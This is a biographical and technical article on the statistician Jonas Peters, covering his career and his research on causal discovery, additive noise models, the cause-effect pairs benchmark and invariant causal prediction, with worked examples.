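# The career and research of Jonas Peters

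## His posts and honours, and the problem he works on

Jonas Peters (born 1984 in Nordhorn, Germany) is a statistician and professor in the Seminar for Statistics, the statistics group of the mathematics department at ETH Zürich in Switzerland. He works on causal inference, the study of how to learn from data what would happen if someone changed a system. Much of his research concerns causal discovery, inferring from data which variables cause which. ETH Zürich also lists computational statistics and applications among his fields. He wrote the textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* (2017) with Dominik Janzing and Bernhard Schölkopf.

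Peters studied mathematics in Heidelberg and Cambridge, then did his doctorate at both the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen and ETH. The University of Copenhagen's *Jonas Peters, associate professor in Statistics* lists his supervisors as Schölkopf, Janzing and the ETH statistician Peter Bühlmann. He finished in 2012 and was a postdoc at ETH until 2015 on a Marie Curie fellowship, a European Union grant for researchers who move between countries. He was also a visiting researcher in the United States, working with Léon Bottou at Microsoft Research, Martin Wainwright at Berkeley and Peter Spirtes at Carnegie Mellon. After the fellowship he led the causality group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, also in Tübingen.

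He moved to Copenhagen in August 2016. The University of Copenhagen's *Jonas Peters, Professor of Statistics* records his promotion three years later, when he was the youngest member of the mathematics faculty. He returned to Zürich between January 2023 and March 2024. Aarhus University's *Econometrics and Business Statistics Seminar* still listed him as a speaker from Copenhagen for 25 January 2023, and Julius von Kügelgen began a postdoc with him at ETH in March 2024.

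| Date | Post or honour |
|---|---|
| Before the doctorate | Mathematics at Heidelberg and Cambridge |
| 2012 | Doctorate, Tübingen and ETH Zürich |
| 2012 (announced in Tübingen in January 2013) | ETH Medal for the thesis |
| 2012–2015 | Marie Curie fellow, ETH Zürich |
| 2015–2016 | Group leader, Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems |
| June 2016 | Election to the Junge Akademie |
| 17 August 2016 | Associate professor, University of Copenhagen |
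| 2018 | Teaching prize of Copenhagen's science faculty |
| 1 July 2019 | Professor, University of Copenhagen |
| September 2019 | Guy Medal in Bronze, Royal Statistical Society |
| March 2021 | Selection for the COPSS Leadership Academy |
| 25 November 2021 | Silver medal, Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters |
| July 2022 | Test of Time honorable mention, International Conference on Machine Learning |
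| Between January 2023 and March 2024 | Professor, ETH Zürich |

### The honours

Some of these prizes are for a particular piece of work. ETH gave Peters its silver medal for an outstanding doctoral thesis, which the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (2013) lists as *Restricted Structural Equation Models for Causal Inference*. *On causal and anticausal learning*, a paper from the same year as his doctorate, received an honorable mention a decade later for the Test of Time award at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, 2022). He shares the mention with Schölkopf, Janzing, Eleni Sgouritsa, Kun Zhang and Joris Mooij.

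Britain's Royal Statistical Society awarded Peters its Guy Medal in Bronze, which recognises excellent work within fifteen years of a first degree. The citation, reprinted in the University of Copenhagen's *Bronze Medal to Jonas Peters from the Royal Statistical Society*, highlights two papers in the society's own journal. The first, written with Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen and read to the society in 2016, introduced invariant causal prediction, a method that searches for causes by comparing data from different conditions. The second, written with Niklas Pfister, Bühlmann and Schölkopf and dated 2017, gives a test of whether several variables are all independent of one another, not merely independent in pairs. Many causal models assume that the random disturbances in a system are jointly independent, and researchers need a test of this sort to check such models.

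Each year the Danish academy awards its silver medal to a researcher in Denmark under forty, alternating between the humanities and the natural sciences, for a dissertation or for work published in the previous five years. The medal comes with 100,000 kroner for research. Peters planned to spend the money on a workshop bringing together natural scientists and data scientists, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Royal Academy's silver medal to Jonas Peters* (2021). The assessment committee praised his mentoring as well as his research. Students in his course on statistics and causality had earlier nominated him for the faculty's teaching prize, according to the University Post's *No coincidence. Causality professor named SCIENCE Teacher of the Year*.

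The two remaining distinctions are memberships. The Junge Akademie, a German academy for early-career researchers, elected Peters as one of ten new members, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Jonas Peters New Member of the German "Young Academy"* (2016). He sat on the academy's board from 2017 to 2019. The Committee of Presidents of Statistical Societies (COPSS), a joint body of North American statistical societies, chose him for the first group in its Leadership Academy.

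### Predicting a system and changing it

On receiving the Danish medal, Peters remarked that machine learning keeps getting better at prediction, but that often people want to change the world and not only predict it. A good predictor can be useless for that purpose, and a system of three variables is enough to show why:

X1 = A

Y = 2·X1 + B

X2 = Y + C

Here A, B and C are independent random disturbances, or noise terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For example, X1 could be the severity of an infection, Y how far a patient's temperature departs from normal, and X2 the reading of a poor thermometer.

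Equations of this kind make up a structural causal model, which has one equation for each variable, written as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. In each equation, the right side determines the left. Rearranging the third equation to Y = X2 − C is correct algebra but gives a false account of the system, since subtracting an error from a thermometer reading does not cause the temperature.

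Suppose someone wants to predict Y and has a large amount of data on all three variables. The best linear prediction from X2 alone is 5/6 of X2, which accounts for about 83 percent of the variance of Y. The best prediction from X1 alone is 2·X1, which accounts for 80 percent. So the thermometer (X2) predicts Y slightly better than the infection (X1) does, although the infection is the cause. The best formula using both is X1 + 0.5·X2, which accounts for 90 percent.

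An intervention is an outside change to one or more equations of the model, such as fixing a variable at a value. To set X2 to 3, one replaces the third equation with X2 = 3. The other two equations don't change, so Y still averages 0, although the formula that predicts Y from X2 alone would give 2.5. Setting X2 doesn't affect Y, just as holding the thermometer over a candle doesn't give the patient a fever. Raising X1 by one does raise Y, by two on average, because X1 appears in the equation for Y with the factor 2.

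The formula with both variables is the most misleading of the three because it is the most accurate. A reader who took its coefficients for causal effects would conclude that raising X1 by one raises Y by one, and that raising X2 by one raises Y by a half. Although the formula is correct for prediction, both of these conclusions are wrong, and more data would not correct them.

### Data from more than one environment

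Interventions matter even to someone who only wants to predict, because the system may have changed by the time they need the prediction. Peters gave a different country or a different experiment as examples of such a change in his inaugural lecture as professor (abstract in the University of Copenhagen's *Inaugural lectures by Jonas Peters and Karim Adiprasito*). Each of these cases is an environment, meaning one of several conditions under which someone collected data on the same system.

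In a second environment, the thermometer is worse, so the variance of C is 9 instead of 1, and nothing else differs. The table gives the average squared error of the three formulas when fitted in the first environment and used unchanged in the second.

| Formula for predicting Y | Error in the first environment | Error in the second environment |
|---|---|---|
| 2·X1 | 1 | 1 |
| (5/6)·X2 | 0.83 | 6.39 |
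| X1 + 0.5·X2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

The formula built on the cause was at first the worst of the three and is now the best. The relation between Y and X1 is invariant, meaning that it is the same in both environments, but the relation between Y and X2 is not. In a talk abstract in the University of Lausanne's *Seminar by Jonas Peters from University of Copenhagen*, Peters stated the general principle that a prediction using only the direct causes of the target remains valid when someone intervenes on the predictors.

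The causal formula is robust, but it is less accurate than the formula with both variables unless the system changes enough. If the variance of C rises only to 2, the formula with both variables has an error of 0.75, which is still lower than the causal formula's. The two errors are equal at a variance of 3. Someone who expects the future to look much like the past therefore has reason to keep the thermometer reading in the formula.

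The principle also assumes that the change leaves the equation for Y unchanged. If a new strain of the infection raised temperature by three per unit of severity instead of two, the causal formula would fail too. In a short account of the field from December 2018, hosted by the University of Copenhagen, Peters wrote only that causal ideas "may give us a hint" about which parts of a model to trust after such a shift, and he called the link between causality and robustness mainly unexplored.

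### Hidden confounders

So far the data have included every variable that matters. In practice they rarely do. Suppose a second illness, H, which nobody recorded, both worsens the infection and raises the temperature directly:

X1 = H + A

Y = 2·X1 + H + B

H also has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the noise terms. It is a hidden confounder, an unobserved variable that influences both a predictor and the target. Raising X1 by one through an intervention still raises Y by two on average. But in the data, patients with a high X1 also tend to have a high H, so the slope of the best linear prediction of Y from X1 includes part of H's effect and is 2.5. Collecting more data on X1 and Y, however much, does not bring the slope down to 2.

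The confounder also breaks invariance. If the variance of A rises from 1 to 3 in another environment, H accounts for a smaller share of the variation in X1 and the slope drops to 2.25. Predictions from the direct cause are then unreliable, even though the equation for Y has not changed. Confounding therefore makes it harder both to estimate causal effects and to make predictions that hold in other environments. Peters spoke about this connection at the University of Zurich in October 2025, in a talk that DM3L announced as *Causality, Hidden Confounding, and Robustness*.

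### When the equations are unknown

All these calculations started from known equations. A researcher doing causal discovery has only the data and wants to recover the equations, or at least which variable appears in which. Even without a hidden confounder this can be impossible. Go back to the first system, leave out X2, and suppose that the noise follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Now compare it with a rival model in which the temperature comes first and determines the severity:

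Y = D

X1 = 0.4·Y + E

Here D and E are independent and normal, with variances 5 and 0.2. The two models produce the same joint distribution of X1 and Y, so no statistical test on such data can favour one over the other, however large the sample. But they predict different effects of interventions. Setting X1 to 1 gives an average Y of 2 under the first model and 0 under the second.

Statisticians call a feature of the model identifiable if the probability distribution of the observed data determines it under the stated assumptions. In this example the direction of the arrow between X1 and Y is not identifiable. To identify it, a researcher needs stronger assumptions or other data.

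Data from another environment can be enough to tell the two models apart. Raising the variance of A in the first model leaves the slope for predicting Y from X1 at 2, whereas raising the variance of E in the rival model from 0.2 to 1 lowers the slope to about 1.1. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters developed after his doctorate, uses such differences. In his thesis, he had mostly asked which restrictions on the equations would make the causal direction identifiable from a single environment.

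## Doctoral work in Tübingen and Zürich

Peters worked on these restrictions with two groups. In Tübingen he belonged to the department of Bernhard Schölkopf, a machine learning researcher. Schölkopf's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists directorships at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics until 2010 and at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems since 2011, which is why sources name different institutes for Peters's doctorate. The University of Copenhagen names Biological Cybernetics, which is also the address given in Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf's *Causal Inference on Discrete Data using Additive Noise Models* (2009).

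The Tübingen group was already working on how to tell cause from effect. It included Dominik Janzing, who later wrote a textbook with Peters and Schölkopf, and Joris Mooij. After his doctorate in 2007, Mooij spent three years at the institute as a postdoc on causal discovery, according to the University of Amsterdam's *Biography*. Arthur Gretton, whom Schölkopf names among his former students and postdocs, developed the group's standard test of independence with colleagues.

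Peter Bühlmann in Zürich brought expertise in mathematical statistics to the doctoral work. He works on causal inference and on methods for models with very many variables, according to the Leopoldina's *Curriculum Vitae Prof. Dr. Peter Bühlmann*. ETH awarded Peters the degree for his thesis, *Restricted structural equation models for causal inference* (2012), and later awarded the thesis a medal.

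### Why the equations need a restriction

One can draw a structural causal model as a graph, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Older methods of causal discovery look for conditional independences in the data. In the chain from infection to temperature to thermometer reading, once the temperature is known, knowing about the infection does not help predict the reading. The reversed chain has the same property, and so does a graph in which the temperature causes both other variables, so these methods cannot distinguish the three graphs. With only two variables, there is no third to condition on, so the methods cannot determine the direction of the arrow.

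Writing equations instead of drawing graphs does not by itself help identify the causal graph. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013), which takes some of its background material from the thesis, proved that unrestricted equations can fit any graph whose independences hold in the data. For two variables, the noise can be defined as the percentile of Y among all cases with the same X. This percentile is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever X is, so it is independent of X, and together with X it determines Y. The same construction works with X and Y exchanged, so both directions fit perfectly and the data cannot distinguish them.

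The way out is to allow only equations of a certain form, chosen so that usually just one direction can take that form.

### The additive noise method

In an additive noise model, Y = f(X) + N, where the noise N is independent of X. Changing X moves the distribution of Y up or down but leaves its shape alone. In the other direction, the shape of the distribution of X usually changes with Y. The method looks for this difference:

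1. Estimate the average of Y at each value of X, and subtract it from Y to get the residual.
2. Test whether the residual is independent of X.
3. Repeat both steps with X and Y exchanged.
4. Prefer the direction in which the residual is independent of the input.

Suppose that X and N are both uniform on [-1, 1] and that Y = X + N. In the forward direction, from X to Y, the residual is N, which ranges over [-1, 1] at every value of X, so the test passes. In the backward direction, the average of X at a given Y is Y/2, and the table shows the residual after subtracting this average from X.

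| Value of Y | Possible values of X | Backward residual, X − Y/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -1 to 1 | -1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0 to 1 | -0.5 to 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 only | 0 only |

At Y = 2, X and N must both be at their maximum, so X has only one possible value. At Y = 0, X can lie anywhere in its range. The backward residual therefore depends on Y, and the method correctly identifies X as the cause. A correlation test would not detect this dependence, because the residual averages zero at every value of Y. The method needs a test that detects every kind of dependence, as Gretton's Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion does given enough data.

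Now let X and N be normal with variance 1. The average of X at a given Y is still Y/2, and the residual is still uncorrelated with Y. But the residual and Y are now jointly normal, so zero correlation implies that they are independent. The backward residual has variance 1/2 at every value of Y, both directions pass, and the method cannot distinguish them. The infection example had the same ambiguity when its noise was normal.

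Shohei Shimizu and colleagues showed in 2006 that the causal direction can be identified in linear models, except when the noise is normal. If the forward equation is linear, a linear backward equation with independent noise exists only when the cause and the noise are both normal. Patrik Hoyer and colleagues proved in 2009 that the direction can usually be identified when the function is nonlinear, even with normal noise. Peters and colleagues thank Hoyer for the collaboration that began the work on nonlinear models.

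The model Y = X² + N, with X symmetric around zero, shows why nonlinearity helps. A large Y means that X is near one of two values with opposite signs, while a small Y means that X is near zero. Shifting a single noise distribution up or down cannot describe both situations. Some models that are nonlinear in one or both directions are still reversible, but only if the function, the noise and the distribution of the cause closely match. Under mild conditions, once the function and the noise are fixed, the distributions of the cause that allow a reversal all lie in a three-dimensional space, whereas the space of all continuous distributions is infinite-dimensional.

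Peters mainly extended these results. Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf adapted the method to discrete variables, including those with only finitely many values, and proved that a model in one direction still generally rules out a model in the other. The 2013 paper dealt with systems of more than two variables.

### More than two variables

Checking each arrow separately with the two-variable criterion is not enough to identify a whole causal graph. Two variables can each be far from normal and still have a linear relation with normal noise once a common cause is held fixed, and the arrow between them is then reversible. Peters and colleagues therefore apply the condition to the distributions that remain when other variables are held fixed. This makes the whole graph identifiable if there are no hidden confounders or feedback loops.

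They also gave an algorithm, regression with subsequent independence test (RESIT). It works because a variable with no effects of its own has noise independent of all the other variables. RESIT regresses each variable on all the rest, takes the one whose residual is least dependent on them, puts it last in the causal order and repeats this on the remaining variables. A second pass removes unnecessary arrows. They proved that RESIT finds the correct graph given unlimited data and a perfect independence test, which settled an earlier conjecture by Mooij and colleagues.

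RESIT's results with limited data were mixed. In simulations with 15 variables, nonlinear equations and 500 observations, it made 10.1 errors per graph on average, against 13.9 for the PC algorithm, a standard method that uses conditional independences. With linear equations and non-normal noise it made 51.2, close to the 57.6 of random guessing, while Shimizu's method made 3.4. The errors came mostly from failing to remove arrows, and RESIT did much better on a measure of whether the graph correctly predicts the effects of interventions. Peters and his coauthors called scaling up to more than 20 variables a major challenge.

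They also tried the approach on altitude, average temperature and hours of sunshine at 349 German weather stations. Shimizu's linear method gave temperature as a cause of altitude. Searches that allowed nonlinear relationships correctly gave altitude as a cause of both other variables, but they also gave temperature as a cause of sunshine, when the researchers expected the opposite. The temperature residuals failed the independence test at the usual 5 percent level. Geographical location may be a hidden confounder, and clouds may create feedback between temperature and sunshine.

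### Equal error variances

Peters and Bühlmann proved that the graph can be identified even with linear equations and normal noise, as long as all the noise terms have the same variance. The proof is in *Identifiability of Gaussian structural equation models with equal error variances* (2012), which appeared in *Biometrika* in 2014.

In the infection example, both noise terms in the true model have variance 1. The rival model, with the arrow reversed, produces the same data only if its noise variances are 5 and 0.2, so anyone who knows that the noise variances are equal can discard it. The effect receives variation from the cause and adds noise with the same variance as the cause, so its total variance must be larger, in this case 5 compared with 1 for the cause.

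For larger systems, Peters and Bühlmann suppose that two different graphs produce the same distribution, then find a pair of variables whose arrow points in opposite directions in the two graphs. When they fix the pair's other direct causes, one of the two variables would need two different variances, which is a contradiction.

To estimate the graph, they score candidates by how well they fit the data, with a penalty for every arrow. Twenty variables allow about 2.3 × 10^72 graphs, too many to score them all, so the search moves step by step from one graph to a better neighbour. On simulated sparse graphs of 20 variables with 1,000 observations, the method's average error was 2.7, compared with 10.1 for the PC algorithm. With 40 variables and only 100 observations, it did worse than the PC algorithm, with an average error of 44.7 compared with 29.6.

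The method's result depends on the choice of units, which is its weakness. Suppose a hospital records the severity of the infection in numbers ten times as large. The variance of X1 becomes 100, and the variance of Y stays at 5. The noise variances are now 100 and 1 in the true direction and 5 and 20 in the wrong one. Each model has one arrow, so the score favours the direction with the smaller total, and the method reverses cause and effect. Peters and colleagues conceded that this makes the theorem useless in many applications. The assumption of equal noise variances is more plausible when all the variables are of the same kind and in the same units, as in the cases Peters and Bühlmann had in mind. Peña (2018), in *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Dependent Errors Having Equal Variances*, extended the theorem to some models whose noise terms depend on one another,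 and likewise left the assumption to be judged field by field.

Researchers can check whether the equal-variance assumption is badly wrong by comparing the model's score with that of a model that lets the variances differ. In simulations with 10 variables, the comparison favored the equal-variance model in 88 percent of runs when the true variances lay between 0.8 and 1.2, and in 7 percent when they lay between 0.6 and 1.4. Even when the variances differed much more, the equal-variance method did no worse than the PC algorithm. A later theorem, in *Identifiability of Gaussian Structural Equation Models with Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Error Variances* (2019), requires a strictly weaker condition and covers some models with unequal variances.

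### The cause-effect pairs benchmark

Real noise need not be additive, and results proved for additive noise models may not hold when it isn't. Mooij, Peters, Janzing, Schölkopf and Jakob Zscheischler therefore assembled pairs of real variables whose causal direction they could justify from outside knowledge. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) presents 100 pairs from 37 datasets in fields such as meteorology, biology, medicine and economics. In one pair, the altitude of a weather station is the cause and the temperature there is the effect.

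The tests used the 95 pairs in which each variable is a single number. Each method had to output a direction for every pair. The additive noise method's output was the direction with the weaker dependence between residual and input, even if neither direction passed the independence test. Many pairs were closely related, such as the age of abalone paired with four measures of their weight. Each dataset therefore had a total weight of one, so the benchmark counted as 37 pairs.

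The original additive noise method chose correctly in 63 percent of cases, plus or minus 10, where guessing would give 50. In an earlier test on 86 pairs, Peters and colleagues had reported 72 percent, plus or minus 6, with no mistakes in the fifth of decisions made most confidently. That test weighted related pairs less strictly, and its 86 pairs counted as 68. The lower figure is safer to rely on. Mooij and colleagues had compared 37 variants of their methods, and with that many, some variant will look good by luck. They estimated that an accuracy of 65 percent would need about 120 independent pairs to be statistically significant, and concluded that their benchmark was too small to settle whether any of the methods beat chance.

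They answered the worry about misfit mainly with simulations. They generated data with noise that was not additive, added measurement error to both variables and, in one setting, included a hidden confounder. Versions of the method using Gretton's criterion still scored between 63 and 85 percent across the simulated and real data, so the method can tolerate at least some violations of the kinds they simulated. But variants that also assumed normal distributions did little better than chance on the real pairs, probably because real data seldom fit that assumption.

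A very crude rule, which compares only the standard deviation of each variable with its range, was among the better performers on the real pairs but did no better than chance on most of the simulated data. A good score on the real pairs can therefore come from an accidental feature of the pairs chosen. The authors advised collecting more pairs before inventing more methods.

Even a reliable method of this kind would be limited, because it assumes that one of the two variables causes the other. Mooij and colleagues did not claim that it could distinguish such a pair from two variables related only through a hidden confounder.

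## Postdoc in Zürich and group leader in Tübingen

After his doctorate Peters stayed in Zürich, at the Seminar for Statistics, where he worked with Bühlmann and Nicolai Meinshausen. His fellowship brought ETH about €185,000 and had two main goals, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects. The first was to extend the methods of his thesis to systems with far more variables than samples. In 2014 Bühlmann, Peters and Ernest published such a method for causal additive models.

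The second goal was to learn causal structure from data collected under different conditions. Peters's example was a plant whose genes may affect one another differently during a drought. He wrote in the proposal that he knew of no method for such data. This was somewhat too strong, since his later paper cites several precursors, including Tian and Pearl's *Causal discovery from changes* (2001).

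### Advertisements at Microsoft

Two of the three researchers Peters visited in the United States worked close to his existing interests. Martin Wainwright at Berkeley later co-edited a handbook of graphical models, and Peter Spirtes at Carnegie Mellon is one of the inventors of the PC algorithm, against which Peters had tested his own methods. Peters worked with the third, Léon Bottou at Microsoft Research, on a commercial problem, the placement of advertisements next to Bing search results. The first version of their paper dates from September 2012, and the July 2013 revision gives Peters's address as Tübingen, with a note that he had moved to ETH, so the work probably began before the postdoc.

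Bing estimated how likely a user was to click on each ad and used the estimates to choose and place the ads. Its engineers wanted to know what would happen if they changed the estimates. Testing a change on live users requires fully implementing it and takes a couple of months. Existing records can mislead, as Bottou, Peters and colleagues showed in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) with about 4,000 result pages from three hours of traffic. The table gives the share of pages on which the user clicked on the second ad.

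| Estimate for the first ad | All pages | Low estimate for the second ad | High estimate for the second ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.2% | 5.1% | 18.1% |
| High | 7.5% | 4.8% | 15.6% |

Over all pages, an attractive first ad seems to help the second, but within each of the other two columns it seems to hurt. This is probably because people who are looking for something to buy click more on every ad, so the purpose of the search influences both the estimates and the clicks. Even the comparison within columns could be wrong if there are other confounders.

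They solved this by adding some randomness to the running system and then reweighting the records. Suppose the engine shows a certain layout 10 percent of the time, and a proposed version would show it 20 percent of the time. Each recorded page with that layout then counts double in the estimate of clicks under the new version. Because the engineers set the probabilities, they know the right weights without knowing why users click. The estimates become imprecise if the proposed version differs greatly from the current one, because a few pages with large weights then dominate.

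Biologists and economists seldom have this much control. Their data more often come from conditions that someone else changed, or that changed on their own, with no exact record of the differences.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed a method for data of this sort, and acknowledged Marie Curie funding for it. The method needs a target variable Y, a list of possible predictors and data from at least two environments. Its central assumption is that for some set S of the predictors, the following equation holds in every environment:

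Y = m + (a weighted sum of the predictors in S) + N

The constant m and the weights are the same in every environment. The noise N is independent of the predictors in S and has the same distribution in every environment. The distribution of the predictors may change in any way.

In a linear structural causal model, the direct causes of Y form such a set, provided that no intervention touches the equation for Y and that there are no hidden confounders between Y and its causes. Economists had known since the 1940s that causal relations have this kind of stability. The new idea was to reason in the other direction, and to search for causes by looking for stable relations:

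1. For every subset of the predictors, including the empty set, test at significance level α whether its relation to Y is invariant.
2. Keep all the subsets that the test does not reject.
3. Output only the variables that appear in every one of these subsets.

The faster of their two tests fits a single linear regression to all the data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment. The researcher has to know which environment each observation comes from, but not which variables changed between environments or how.

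If the assumption holds, then with probability at least 1 − α the output contains only true causes. The test rejects the true set of causes with probability at most α. When it accepts that set, the output contains no false cause, because the output includes only variables that appear in every accepted set. Mistakes about other subsets do not affect this argument, and wrongly accepting one can only remove variables from the output. The method can therefore run thousands of tests without correcting for their number.

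Each accepted subset also gives confidence intervals for the weights, where every variable left out has a weight of zero. The combined range of these intervals contains the true causal effects with probability at least 1 − 2α.

### The method on three variables

In the earlier example, the severity of an infection (X1) determines a patient's temperature (Y), which determines a thermometer reading (X2). Suppose that in a second environment the variance of X1 is 4 instead of 1, and the variance of the thermometer's noise is 17 instead of 1. The noise in Y has variance 1 in both. With unlimited data, the four possible regressions give these results:

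| Predictors | Slopes, first environment | Slopes, second environment | Residual variance, first and second | Invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5 and 17 | No |
| X1 | 2 | 2 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| X2 | 5/6 | 1/2 | 0.83 and 8.5 | No |
| X1 and X2 | 1 and 1/2 | 17/9 and 1/18 | 0.5 and 0.94 | No |

Only the set {X1} passes, so the method returns X1. It does so even if all the noise is normally distributed. With such noise, data from a single environment could not show whether X1 causes Y or Y causes X1.

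The result depends on which variables change. If the variance of X1 had stayed at 1, Y would have had variance 5 in both environments, and both the empty set and {X1} would have passed. These sets share no variable, so the method would have returned nothing. If only the variance of X1 had changed, {X1} and {X1, X2} would both have passed, and the output would again have been X1. The method therefore needs the change in the infection to identify the cause, but not the change in the thermometer.

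Peters and colleagues proved more general results for linear models with normal noise. A separate intervention on each predictor is enough to identify all the direct causes of Y, as long as each intervention changes its predictor's mean or variance. In some graphs, a single intervention on the direct cause furthest downstream is nearly always enough. An intervention on an effect of Y can only rule that effect out as a cause.

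### Simulations, yeast genes and American pupils

In simulations with 100 different settings, invariant causal prediction named a false cause in at most about 5 percent of runs at a confidence level of 95 percent, as guaranteed. The competing methods offer no such guarantee, and their error rates reached 40 percent or more. Invariant causal prediction was less successful at finding the complete set of causes. It was the best method for this in 23 of the settings, while Shimizu's linear method was best in 54. A user who wants the best single guess at the causes may therefore prefer another method.

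The yeast data were a harder test, because Peters and his coauthors could check their predictions against experiments. Kemmeren and colleagues had measured the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains, each with one gene deleted. Peters and his coauthors treated the ordinary yeast as one environment and the deletion strains as the other. They divided the deletions into three parts and predicted the effects of those in each part using only the other two. They counted a prediction as correct if deleting the supposed cause pushed the target gene's activity into the highest or lowest 1 percent of its usual range.

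Six of the method's eight checkable predictions were correct. Random guessing would be right 9.2 percent of the time and get more than four of eight right less than once in a thousand attempts. The alternative methods got one or two of their eight strongest predictions right.

This is good evidence that the method finds real effects, but not that its guarantee holds for such data. The researchers set the significance level so that, if all the assumptions were true, the chance of even one false cause would be at most 1 percent, yet two of the eight predictions failed. Some of the assumptions were probably false, as the researchers expected, although a single deletion experiment can also be misleading. The results also depended on how well the model had to fit before the method made a prediction. With a more lenient threshold, the same version of the method made 21 predictions, of which 9 were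 right.

The second data set covers 4,739 pupils from about 1,100 American high schools, and the target is whether a pupil went on to earn a bachelor's degree. Nobody had intervened, so the researchers made two environments by splitting the pupils at the median distance to the nearest four-year college, 10 miles. This is valid if the splitting variable is not an effect of the target, and the distance was fixed before the pupils finished their education. The researchers also assumed that distance has no direct influence on earning a degree, but if it does, the method will usually find fewer causes rather than produce false ones.

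The test accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 subsets of predictors. At the 90 percent confidence level, only two variables had effects clearly different from zero. A high score on an achievement test raised the chance of a degree, and having a father without a college degree lowered it. Both effects are plausible, but no experiment exists to check them against, and the paper presents the analysis only as an illustration.

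### Where the assumptions fail

Suppose the second environment is a hospital that gives its patients a fever drug. The drug changes the equation for Y, so the true causes no longer pass the test. Usually no other set passes either, and the method returns nothing. Sometimes the researcher knows which samples to leave out. For each target gene, for example, the yeast analysis omitted the strain lacking that gene. When the researcher doesn't know, Peters and colleagues suggest assuming a maximum number of affected environments, say two out of ten. A set then passes if it is invariant across at least eight of the ten.

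Hidden confounders also break the test. In the earlier example with an unrecorded illness H, the slope of Y on X1 changes with the variance of A, so the test rejects the true cause:

X1 = H + A

Y = 2·X1 + H + B

The proposed remedy replaces regression with a search for any number g such that Y − g·X1 has the same distribution in every environment. Here that difference equals (2 − g)·A + (3 − g)·H + B. A drops out only if g is 2, so only the true causal effect meets this condition.

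In this approach the environment serves as an instrumental variable: it affects the target only through the predictor and is independent of the hidden confounder. The standard instrumental-variable method requires the instrument to shift the average of the predictor, and it can handle only one predictor per instrument. With the invariance approach, a change in variance can be enough, and two environments can reveal the effects of several predictors. However, searching over all combinations of values for g requires computation that grows exponentially with the number of predictors. Rothenhäusler, Heinze, Peters and Meinshausen developed a more practical method, backShift, for cases where each environment adds independent random shifts to the variables.

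The authors proved that even if a researcher overlooks the confounder and uses the original test, the output still contains only direct or indirect causes of Y, provided there is enough data and no effects in the system cancel exactly. The method can thus mistake an indirect cause for a direct one, but it should not mistake an effect for a cause.

Most of these failures end in an empty or incomplete output. This protects the user from false claims, but an empty output is useless, and the user cannot tell from it whether the assumptions failed or the environments were too similar. Adding environments helps because it can eliminate more subsets, which can only enlarge the set of identifiable causes. Merging environments can shrink that set, though it gives each test more data.

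The number of subsets doubles with each additional predictor. The search can stop early if the empty set is accepted or if two accepted sets share no predictors, since the output must then be empty. Getting a non-empty answer normally requires testing every subset or restricting the subsets in advance. For the yeast, the researchers used a standard prediction method to choose ten candidate causes for each gene and tested only sets of up to three, which leaves 176 subsets per gene. This preselection weakens the guarantee because it may discard a true cause.

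The original method also requires known environments. Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2018), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, removed this requirement for sequential observations, such as economic time series. They test directly whether the relation between Y and a set of predictors stays constant over time, by comparing many stretches of the sequence with one another. The more obvious approach, estimating when the environment changed and then applying the original method, can invalidate the guarantee or make the test less powerful. Their method has the same guarantee as the original if Y depends linearly on its causes with unchanging coefficients and normal noise.

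This version can detect causes that act within a single time step. Granger causality, the best-known approach to causes in time series, usually misses these because it uses one variable's past values to predict another. However, this version works only if the predictors' statistical behaviour changes at some point. Pfister and colleagues applied it to monetary policy.

### The causality group in Tübingen

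The November 2015 version of the invariance paper lists addresses for Peters in both Tübingen and Zürich. The group he led in Tübingen grew out of a project that Janzing started in Karlsruhe in 2003. Janzing founded the group with Schölkopf, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems.

The Tübingen department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems also worked with the idea of invariance. *Empirical Inference* (2016), the department's report to its advisory board, describes causal mechanisms as autonomous, meaning that they generally contain no information about one another and that changing one often leaves the others unchanged. The department used this assumption to connect causality with ordinary machine learning problems.

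One of these is semi-supervised learning, in which a program learns from a few complete examples and many that lack the value to be predicted. Suppose the task is to predict temperature from the severity of an infection. If the mechanisms are autonomous, further data on severity alone contain no information about how severity affects temperature, so they should not help. Further thermometer readings might help, because temperature causes the readings and so affects their distribution. A researcher who knows the causal direction therefore knows whether to expect incomplete examples to help. The report also cites a preprint by Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf, Turner and Peters on prediction in new environments, a subject Peters took up at length in Copenhagen.

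### *Elements of Causal Inference*

The year after he left Tübingen, Peters published the textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* (2017) with Janzing and Schölkopf, his two former supervisors there. It explains why statistics needs causal models, how to calculate the effects of interventions from such a model, and how to learn one from data. It also covers the uses of causal ideas in machine learning. Schölkopf wrote in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) that much of his understanding of causality had gone into the book.

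The book treats each of these topics first for two variables and then for larger systems. Causal discovery is particularly hard with only two variables, but Peters and his co-authors argue that studying the asymmetries between one cause and one effect is highly instructive, and they draw on a decade of their own research. The group's benchmark of cause-effect pairs had left open whether any of the methods beat chance, so the problem's prominence in the book does not mean that it was solved.

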